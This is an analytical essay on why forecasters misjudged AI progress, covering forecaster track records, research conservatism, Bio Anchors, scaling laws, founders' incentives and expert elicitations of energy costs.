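In October 2026, Todd looked back over about eighteen months and ranked the main groups of forecasters. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen.

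The rule works quite well for Amodei's forecast about code if only Anthropic's code counts, but badly for older forecasts about deployment. It would extend Musk's 2015 forecast from two years to six, ending in 2021, more than four years before Tesla carried anyone in Austin without an employee in the car. Todd's evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, revenue and mathematics since early 2025, when all three advanced unusually fast. A similar review of self-driving car forecasts in 2021 would have ranked company leaders last.

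Todd chose the questions, and he is also one of the forecasters he scores. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that nearly everyone was too slow suits him. But he is open about his own mistakes. His forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel included these:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Latest result he gives |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
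| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

The FrontierMath result is a clear miss. The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less certain because scores vary so much between the benchmark's quarterly problem sets. His revenue forecast may prove too optimistic, whereas the superforecasters' estimate of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year was already too low in July.

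He gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% should lead to 8% and then 16%, but he had treated such a rise as a gain of two points. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then improved.

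jessicata's collection points the other way. Of its eleven graded predictions about 2025, eight expected more from AI than happened. One of the exceptions was by Marcus, who correctly said that no system would complete more than four of a list of ten difficult tasks by the end of the year. The two results are compatible, because Todd relied heavily on surveys, whereas jessicata collected striking public statements and acknowledges that these tend to come from optimists.

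AI Forecast Ledger has the same problem, but worse, since it looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year, has a fuller record. Each edition makes around ten predictions for the following twelve months, and the next one grades them all. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. The authors grade their own predictions and give no probabilities, so a success rate of 48% doesn't show whether they were well calibrated. But they publish all their failures, which is rare among people who invest in the technology.

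Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track in mid-2026 and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fall far behind those that companies kept private. The other four are unresolved or too early to grade.

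### Other people's professions

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* in AI as Normal Technology in 2022. They argue that people in deep learning make overconfident forecasts because the field's central belief is that a new problem only needs new training examples. Someone who believes this sees little difference between recognising a cat, judging an essay and predicting who will commit a crime. To such a person, doctors and social workers seem useful mainly for labelling data, so researchers never find out what else they do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers and journalists.

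They also say that neural-network researchers, having proved their own critics wrong, were inclined to dismiss new doubts, even from people who knew a profession well. This fits Hinton in 2016, four years after he won the ImageNet contest.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual reply, that general methods keep succeeding without much help from specialists, fails where there is no clear right answer. In car finance, for example, a team of data scientists struggled even to decide what their program should predict. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, however, that expert knowledge mattered less than expected in chess, Go and some tasks in vision and language, and they quote an old joke that a speech recogniser improves every time its makers fire a linguist.

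Results since 2022 have strengthened the reply. Unlike typewriters, which never composed text, language models now write programs and solve problems that take professional mathematicians days. People who knew the profession also made wrong forecasts, as Terence Tao did about FrontierMath. Still, a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so these successes fall largely in the area where Narayanan and Kapoor expected general methods to do well.

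Ignorance of other people's work may explain Hinton's mistake, but it can't be the main reason executives were wrong about driverless cars, because nearly all of them could drive. A better explanation is Michie's point from 1973 that people underestimate skills they use every day without thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most engineering products meet endless unforeseen situations outside the laboratory, and often need five or ten years to get from a successful prototype to the mass market. Machine-learning researchers had little experience of this, because they had worked mostly on advertisements and recommendations, where a mistake does little harm, whereas one serious mistake by a car can kill someone.

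That may also be why Amodei's forecast about code came closer than the others. He was predicting changes in a profession his own staff practised. But programmers can also test code in seconds and undo a bad change, and they don't need a licence to use an AI system for programming. We can't tell from his forecast whether his staff's experience or these features of programming mattered more.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania credits company leaders with correctly predicting that AI would improve very quickly, but he sees no sign yet of the growth, job losses and upheaval they often predicted alongside it. Todd thinks the leaders were nearly right about capability, and he agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. In 2025 he expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while.

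## Does research conservatism explain the errors?

People who blame universities for the late forecasts usually leave out several steps. In full, the argument is a chain:

1. Research institutions reward work that uses established methods.
2. Researchers therefore learn those methods and come to value them.
3. They therefore expect little from rival methods.
4. Their forecasts of the field's progress therefore come too late.

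The evidence that institutions favour established work is fairly good, but it gets weaker with each further step towards explaining the forecasting errors. A scientist can spend her whole career on safe projects and still accurately predict what risky ones will achieve.

### How institutions treat new ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment conducted with an American medical school as part of a real grant competition. The school asked for new ideas about endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the faculty and gave each of them 15 randomly assigned proposals with the names removed. Each evaluator scored the proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact on care, patients or research. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical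 keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in a published paper.

They found that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as the number of references. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

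The size of that penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. The researchers had the details needed for them for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and without them the gap was a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel ideas may simply be worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down.

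Scientists also choose mostly safe topics for themselves. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a preprint of their 2015 article, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) examined the chemicals mentioned in about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts and counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same paper. From 1983 to 2008, 14.2% of links were new, and the rest repeated links already published. The share of new links stayed about the same throughout, even though untried combinations grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

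Other scientists cited the new work more. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. A scientist who only wants citations would therefore benefit from trying a new link if the project is at least 76% (8.38 / 11.00) as likely to end in a publication as a safe one. For a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. Foster and colleagues guess that risky projects fail too often to meet these thresholds, which would make caution the better strategy, but they could not check this because failed projects left no papers to count.

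Novel research also tends to be rewarded late. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016; final version 2017) tracked citations to about a million papers from 2001 for 14 years. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and 11% qualified. The most novel papers had 40% higher odds than ordinary ones of ending up among the most cited 1% in their field, but their chance was still only about 1.4%. For the first three years, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be in that group. They also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was 18% lower. A hiring committee that relies on recent citations will therefore tend to undervalue such work.

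*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) cites evidence that journal reviewers and editors favour novel manuscripts, while grant panels tend to mark down novel proposals. When a field changes rapidly, a scientist who switches methods may therefore find it easier to publish but harder to get a grant.

Leading scientists can discourage new approaches without actively blocking them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while they were still active. They compared these scientists' small subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had survived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. Non-collaborators published 8.6% more, and the number of their papers that ranked among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%.

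Most of the additional authors came from outside the subfield, and they drew on newer research. Few of the dead scientists had had the power to keep them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a famous expert. They also found fewer newcomers where the expert's close collaborators influenced grants or journals, but this is only a correlation.

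All four studies measure how scientists choose, fund and cite research, not how accurately anyone forecasts. The medical school's evaluators came closest to forecasting because they predicted each proposal's impact, but the experiment did not test the accuracy of those predictions. The studies are also indirect evidence about AI, since three are about biomedicine and the fourth, on citations, covers science as a whole.

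### Why researchers stay with a method

Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 AI researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, in the decade before deep learning took off in 2013. For each later year, they measured how closely each researcher's new papers at these conferences resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Previously successful researchers and those in established teams moved to new topics and methods more slowly.

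After 2013, researchers tended to publish more papers but get fewer citations when they stayed close to their earlier work. In a year when a researcher's papers were ten points more similar to their previous work, the researcher published about 0.3 more papers, and those papers ranked about two percentile points lower in citations. The effect on citations is small, and the statistical model used to estimate it explained only about 3% of the variation in citation rank.

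This supports the idea that success with a method makes people slow to leave it. But the evidence from other fields is mixed. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept revolutionary ideas. Bao and colleagues cite research finding that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones.

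Researchers' choice of methods is also weak evidence of what they believe. Researchers publish less while they learn a new method. A statistician in 2014 could have been convinced that neural networks would outperform her methods and still have kept using them because she needed papers for a promotion. She might have given an excellent forecast if asked. Testing whether conservatism in research carries over to forecasts would require matching researchers' forecasts with their publications to see whether those who adopted new methods slowly also predicted later dates.

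The medical school experiment provides some evidence that experts do not favor work like their own. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Within each group, scores also rose as the proposal got further from the evaluator's own research, by about 1.1 points over the full range. Because the researchers assigned evaluators at random, this result is more reliable than the one about novelty. If researchers simply overvalued the methods they knew, the closest experts should have given the highest scores.

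Researchers have clearly sometimes expected too little from a rival method. The best example in AI is the reception of neural networks in computer vision before 2012, including the reviews that prompted LeCun's angry letter. But after 2021 the surprises came from the field's own standard method, and loyalty to that method should have made researchers too optimistic about it.

### Loyalty to a method can make forecasts too early

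A researcher who unfairly dismisses a rival method may still expect the field to advance quickly by other means. In the 1960s, Minsky and Papert had little faith in neural networks and far too much in programs with explicit rules, and their forecasts were decades too early. Dismissing a rival method leads someone to predict later advances only if they also expect slow progress from the methods they favour. Many vision researchers after 2000 probably did expect slow progress, since their methods' scores were improving slowly.

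The pattern of errors also counts against the idea that academia makes forecasters cautious in general. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who did not depend on academic reviewers for their reputations, underestimated AI more than the experts did. The experts were also too optimistic about green technology, whereas general academic caution should have made them too pessimistic.

Research conservatism could still have added to errors that other people made for other reasons. To estimate how much, we need to know those reasons.

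### Expecting the acceleration to fade

Forecasters had to guess whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often compromised between the old trend and the new one. The LEAP panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon suggests that many other forecasters stayed even closer to the old trend.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the April 2026 record of 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the median expert and the median superforecaster predicted. At the more recent rate of doubling every 4.2 months, it would reach about 6 hours, which was Todd's forecast.

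The match with the older trend may be partly coincidence, since panel members could have reached 3.4 hours in other ways. But if they did rely on that trend, the professional forecasters did so as much as the experts, which makes university culture an unlikely cause.

It is often sensible to expect a burst of progress to fade. Progress can speed up when companies find a new technique, then slow down once they have used up its easiest gains. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the faster and slower trends will predict too little progress if the faster one continues and too much if it stops. A single case in which the faster trend continued is therefore weak evidence that the weights were wrong.

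### Reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale

Todd's other mistake, counting percentage points instead of doublings, can make forecasts from low scores far too low. In percentage points, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 12%, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

A score can't keep doubling indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%. A better rule for the whole range is to double the odds, which are the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing, or p / (1 − p) for a score of p. At 2% the odds are 0.0204, and doubling them nearly doubles the score. At 90% the odds are 9, and doubling them to 18 raises the score only to about 95%.

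The following table starts with a rise from 2% to 4% and continues it under each rule. In the last column, the odds are multiplied by the same amount at every step, slightly more than two:

| Step | Add two points | Double the score | Multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
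| 6 | 14% | Impossible (128%) | 60% |
| 7 | 16% | Impossible | 75% |

Doubling the score is a good approximation up to about 15%. It is noticeably too high by 30%, and useless above 50%.

Whether progress on FrontierMath seems to have slowed down or sped up depends on the scale. The best score was about 2% in November 2024, 40.7% at the end of 2025 and, by Todd's figures, 94% in September 2026. The score doubled more than four times in the first thirteen months but only slightly more than once in the next eight or nine, a sharp slowdown on that scale. The odds of a correct answer doubled about five times in the first period and about four and a half times in the shorter second period, so by that measure progress was somewhat faster in the second. The comparison is rough because Epoch corrected many of the test problems in the meantime.

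People outside universities can misread a scale too. If this mistake caused the errors, we would expect forecasts to be too low mainly for benchmarks with very low early scores, which we would not expect from research conservatism. But misreading the scale can't explain every miss. In Steinhardt's contest, the forecasters expected the MATH score to nearly double in a year, and it rose about sevenfold. They had allowed for proportional growth but greatly underestimated its rate.

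### The wrong number in Biological Anchors

One of the most influential forecasts of human-level AI in the early 2020s came from outside the universities. Ajeya Cotra wrote her Biological Anchors report in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation. Her model put the median date for such AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how it worked:

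- Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with human-level abilities. She did this with several comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, and took a weighted average.
- She estimated how fast the computing power used for training would grow, based on companies' spending and the falling price of computation.
- She added algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result from less computation.
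- She then calculated when the available computing power, adjusted for better methods, would reach the amount required.

The adjusted quantity is called effective compute. Its yearly growth is the growth in physical computing power multiplied by the growth in efficiency. If computing power triples in a year and methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold.

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of a later version of the model with estimates from Epoch AI, and most of his criticisms apply to Cotra's version too. She was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch estimated that their efficiency roughly tripled each year.

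That difference compounds. Over five years, growth of 1.3 times a year gives an improvement of about 3.7 times, while the actual rate of 3 times a year gives 243 times, which is about 65 times as large. Physical computing power was growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so hardware growth alone would have taken more than three years to close that 65-fold gap.

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by two OpenAI researchers. By 2019, a program could match AlexNet's 2012 score with 44 times less computation, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving a narrow benchmark, but could not yet practise on the much harder task of building a human-level system.

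Later research suggested that she should have adjusted in the other direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements, and faster on hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the model. By 2022 she had moved her date to about 2040. Nobody can yet score a forecast for the 2050s, but she clearly assumed too little algorithmic progress, which made her original date later.

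She made a cautious adjustment to a number from a company's researchers, and she had no academic hiring committee to satisfy. Critics might well have blamed the university if a professor had done the same.

### Seeing too many obstacles

Specialists may also judge a whole field by the obstacles in their own problem. Boudreau and colleagues think the experts closest to a proposal's subject gave it lower scores because they noticed more of its flaws. An AI researcher who has spent years on a difficult problem could similarly have many reasons, possibly all correct, to expect slow progress.

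A forecast would be too pessimistic if it assumed that obstacles had to be removed separately when one advance could remove them all. Suppose a problem has ten obstacles, each with a 50% chance of disappearing within a decade. If they are independent, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a single advance would remove them all, the chance is 50%. In 2012, Karpathy listed what a machine had to know to understand the photograph of Obama. His list looks like a series of separate problems in vision, physics and psychology, but training large networks on enormous amounts of text and images made progress on all of them together.

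This explanation fits Karpathy, and perhaps the mathematicians who expected FrontierMath to last for years. If it held generally, specialists would be more pessimistic than outsiders about their own subject, but the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were more optimistic. Specialists probably know more about both recent successes and obstacles, and which affects their forecasts more may depend on how quickly they have been making progress on their own problem.

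### Who counts as an expert

Defenders of the conservatism explanation can reasonably reply to all these comparisons that institutions may have their main effect before anyone makes a forecast, by deciding who counts as an expert. A survey of published authors leaves out people whose papers reviewers rejected, students who left because nobody would supervise their unfashionable projects, and outsiders who never entered the field. If those people were more optimistic about new methods, the average expert would be too cautious even if no university had changed anyone's mind.

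This kind of exclusion can happen, as it did in the life-science subfields that outsiders with newer ideas joined only after the leading expert had died. A survey of those subfields a few years earlier would have missed the outsiders. LeCun's trouble with reviewers and the advice Fei-Fei Li received about ImageNet suggest that AI had similar pressures before 2012. A survey of conference authors in 2010 would probably have included too few people who believed in work like theirs.

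The reply is less convincing for later years. In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning. Bao and colleagues found that the topics of ICML and NeurIPS then became steadily more like ICLR's. AI Impacts drew its 2016 respondents from ICML and NeurIPS, so it could survey many of the people whom vision reviewers had once resisted. The respondents still expected that machines would not match the best students in the Putnam competition until about 2050.

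Selection can also work in the opposite direction if optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI. And selection can't easily explain why the superforecasters of 2022 were even more cautious than the experts, since no AI conference had selected them.

A proper test would compare old forecasts from researchers whose papers were rejected with forecasts from those whose papers were accepted. If the rejected researchers had predicted the advances of 2012 or 2022 much better, research conservatism would deserve more of the blame. The test would also have to include people rejected for ideas that never worked, because counting only the neural-network researchers would bias the sample toward those whose ideas later succeeded.

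## Do entrepreneurial incentives and knowledge produce better forecasts?

Founders and company leaders could earn a reputation for foresight in several ways. They might back a sound theory that the available evidence seems to contradict, or know about results that outsiders haven't seen. They might have the money to make their own forecasts come true, or they might be the lucky few among many who made equally bold forecasts. Only a sound theory or private knowledge would be a reason to trust a founder's next forecast about somebody else's technology.

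### The Wright brothers and the scientists

Two business-school professors, Felin and Holweg (2024), argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that it can be right to believe something more strongly than existing evidence supports. When a machine is truly new, nobody has evidence yet that it will work. In their account, an inventor starts with a belief that looks unreasonable, develops a theory of what would make the machine work, and gets supporting evidence only after running the experiments that the theory suggests. They call the mismatch between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry" and consider it essential to progress.

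Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a machine carrying a person could not fly. Experimenters kept crashing, and the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal was killed in a crash in 1896. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, studied why the earlier machines had failed and how birds positioned their wings to turn. When they found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves. They made their first powered flight in December 1903.

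Felin and Holweg contrast the Wright brothers with Simon Newcomb and Lord Kelvin, more eminent scientists who supposedly declared flight impossible. Newcomb, an American astronomer, made a narrower claim. In 1901 he wrote that a machine able to carry one person from place to place at will would need some new metal or some new force. In October 1903 he accepted that people might learn to fly between continents in the twentieth century, but he doubted that anyone could do it with known materials and engines.

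Newcomb argued that large flying machines are at a disadvantage because doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. The geometry is right, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine can get the doubled lift it needs from each square foot of wing by flying about 41% faster. That takes a powerful, light engine, and petrol engines had become light enough by 1903. In 1905 the Wrights flew 24 miles in circles in a machine made of wood, cloth and wire with such an engine, so even Newcomb's qualified forecast failed within four years.

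The British physicist Lord Kelvin is famous for saying that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but the quotation has no traceable source. His views are better documented in an 1896 letter, in which he declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In a 1902 newspaper interview, he said that aeroplanes would not be a practical success. He was wrong, but he was giving an opinion and did not claim to have a proof.

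Other scientists disagreed with them. Samuel Langley, an astrophysicist, believed in powered flight for years while running the Smithsonian Institution, one of the top posts in American science. In 1896 he flew an unmanned steam-powered model more than half a mile. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person, but it crashed twice in late 1903.

The Wrights were not good forecasters either. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew two years later, and he said that he had avoided predictions ever since. Felin and Holweg instead quote a letter in which he called his belief in flight a disease that might cost him his life. (They say he wrote it to Langley in 1899, but he wrote it to the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900.)

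Wilbur could doubt that success was near and still sensibly continue. The brothers spent roughly $1,000 on their experiments, so if they valued success at $100,000, even a 1% chance of it would have covered the cost. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, but we can infer little from that willingness about how likely the person thinks success is unless we also know the stakes.

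They admit that they chose the flight case "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. Their own judgement of AI now looks wrong. They wrote that a language model "is not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems", but two years later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in the hardest section of FrontierMath.

### What a laboratory can know first

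Private knowledge is a more promising explanation, and scaling laws show how it might improve forecasts. These formulas relate a language model's errors to the resources used to train it. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The model gives each candidate a probability, and its error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

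Kaplan and his colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the computing power, the amount of text and the number of weights in the model, as long as a shortage of one doesn't waste the others. They studied these trends over more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of over ten million to one. With C for computing power and k for a constant, their formula for well-spent computing power is approximately

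L = k × C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A thousand times as much multiplies it by about 0.71, which would lower a model's loss from 3.0 to about 2.1 and raise its typical probability for the correct piece from 5% to 12%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power.

A laboratory can therefore train several small models, fit the formula to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now teaches students to make such predictions.

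The formulas soon became public. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits earlier evidence of such predictable improvement to Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, who published in 2017. Kaplan's paper was public more than a year before Steinhardt's contestants underestimated progress on MATH, but it would not have given them the answer, because a formula for the loss doesn't predict when a model will solve competition problems.

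People inside the companies also misread the evidence at first. Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text about equally. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same computing power.

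Private knowledge gives a clearer advantage in forecasting the next few months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, which gave some of its staff a head start of about seven months. In September 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were still discussing future scores on MMLU, while those staff could already test a model that would reach 86%. OpenAI then kept GPT-4's size, training data and computing power secret, so outsiders learned less from its publication than from Kaplan's paper.

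Companies also have most of the resources needed to make such discoveries. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift in *Science* in 2023:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| New American AI doctorates who joined companies | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Share of time that a company, alone or with a university, had the leading model on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

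Thompson told MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, that academics were being priced out. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) similarly concludes that companies carry out almost all of the training runs that use the most computing power. According to Stanford University's AI Index, nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024 came from companies.

A professor without access to unreleased models may forecast badly for lack of information, even if no one at the university discourages bold claims. But most company employees don't see these models either, which may partly explain why industry staff and computer scientists gave such similar forecasts in LEAP.

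### Making a forecast come true

A founder also knows what the company intends to do. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of appearing within two years if a company pays for the work, and a 5% chance otherwise. An outsider who sees a 50% chance that the company will pay should forecast 32.5%, while the founder, who has already decided to pay, should forecast 60%. The founder can expect a Brier score of 0.24 and the outsider 0.32, although both understand the technology equally well.

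The founder loses this advantage by announcing the budget, if outsiders believe the announcement. Controlling a budget also doesn't help much when money isn't the main obstacle, as Musk's repeated forecasts about self-driving cars showed.

Control over spending is more useful to a forecaster when scaling laws can predict the performance that the spending will produce. A professor who accepted Kaplan's formula in 2020 still had to guess whether anyone would buy a thousand times as much computing power, whereas the head of a large laboratory could help make that decision.

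Sceptics can also influence outcomes. Kelvin's refusal to join the Aeronautical Society did not stop the Wrights, who paid for their own work. But if sceptics had refused to fund an inventor who depended on a grant, the inventor might have had to give up, and the sceptics would then have seemed right.

### A thousand founders

Survivorship bias can make even founders with no special knowledge seem prophetic. Suppose 1,000 founders each predict a different breakthrough, and each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 will be right. Suppose also that every founder publicly claimed to be 90% sure, while a professor gave all 1,000 breakthroughs a 5% chance. Their average Brier scores would be as follows:

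| Forecaster | All 1,000 predictions | The 50 that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Founders who said 90% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Professor who said 5% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The professor forecast much better, but anyone who looks only at the 50 successes will conclude the opposite. Even a second success does not prove that a founder forecasts well. If all 1,000 founders made another prediction with the same odds, two or three of them would probably be right both times.

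We can test for skill by checking how often the 50 winners' next predictions come true. If their success was luck, the rate should still be about 5%. If instead 100 of the original founders had real insight, giving them a 25% chance each, and the other 900 had a chance of just under 3% each, both groups would produce about 25 winners. About 14% of all the winners' next predictions would then come true.

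Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and colleagues ran a similar test on venture-backed companies in their 2008 working paper *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*. They counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 18% for first-time founders. The successful founders seemed to be good at choosing the right industry and the right year, which is close to forecasting. But investors and employees also prefer founders with a successful record, so some of the difference may come from the extra help those founders attract.

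Most founders are overconfident about their own companies. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg, reports a survey of 2,994 new business owners. Of these, 81% rated their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% at ten in ten. They gave lower odds to other businesses like theirs. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones, so the owners' confidence wasn't based on a realistic view of their advantages.

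Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested one possible reason in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In their experiment, students decided whether to enter a market that could support only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and the other entrants lost $10 each. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on skill at puzzles or trivia in others. More students entered when skill counted, especially if the researchers had told them during recruitment that it would. Students recruited this way overlooked that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good. Many expected the entrants as a group to lose money but expected to profit themselves.

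These studies concern people's own prospects, and Camerer and Lovallo's participants weren't founders. Someone could overrate their own company and still forecast the technology well. For example, the founder of an AI company might correctly predict that models will soon write most software but wrongly assume that customers will buy the company's product.

Raising money gives founders a further reason to exaggerate. Venture investors expect many of their companies to fail and hope that a few will earn enormous returns. A founder who admits to a 5% chance of success must compete with others who claim 50%. Experienced investors discount such claims, but if they can't tell who is being honest, they will discount the honest founder's figure too. A long time can also pass before anyone checks the dates that founders predict. But academics who compete for grants may feel similar pressure to exaggerate.

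### Forecasts of energy costs

Energy research allows a more direct comparison because researchers have asked experts in universities, companies and public bodies the same questions. In these studies, called expert elicitations, each expert gives probabilities for outcomes such as the cost of solar power in 2030. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, a 2018 review of these studies by Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, reported that the answers for some technologies differed systematically between the three groups.

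Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, measured how large the differences were by combining 16 elicitations in which 169 experts had estimated the costs of five technologies in 2030. Each expert gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 10% chance that the real cost would be below the low one and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one. Nemet and his colleagues divided the gap between the high and low estimates by the middle one, so a larger number meant less confidence.

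Relative to their middle estimates, academics gave ranges about 12% wider than those of experts in companies, mostly because of the answers about nuclear power. The survey method mattered more, as face-to-face interviews produced ranges 33% wider than online or postal questionnaires.

Academics' wider ranges were probably an advantage. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that actual costs and performance have too often fallen outside experts' ranges.

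Neither academics nor company experts were always more optimistic about costs. In their best-case estimates, academics expected lower costs than company experts did for nuclear power and for capturing carbon dioxide from power stations, but higher costs for biofuels. For solar power, *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues) found that an expert's employer made no difference to the central estimate. If academia made people pessimistic about technology in general, academics should have given higher cost estimates than company experts for most of the five technologies.

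The target year was 2030, so these studies can't yet show which group was more accurate. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) tested accuracy over shorter periods in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, though they compared methods of forecasting, not employers. For six energy technologies, they checked past expert forecasts against actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what two simple formulas would have predicted from the data available at the time:

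- A generalised form of Moore's law assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

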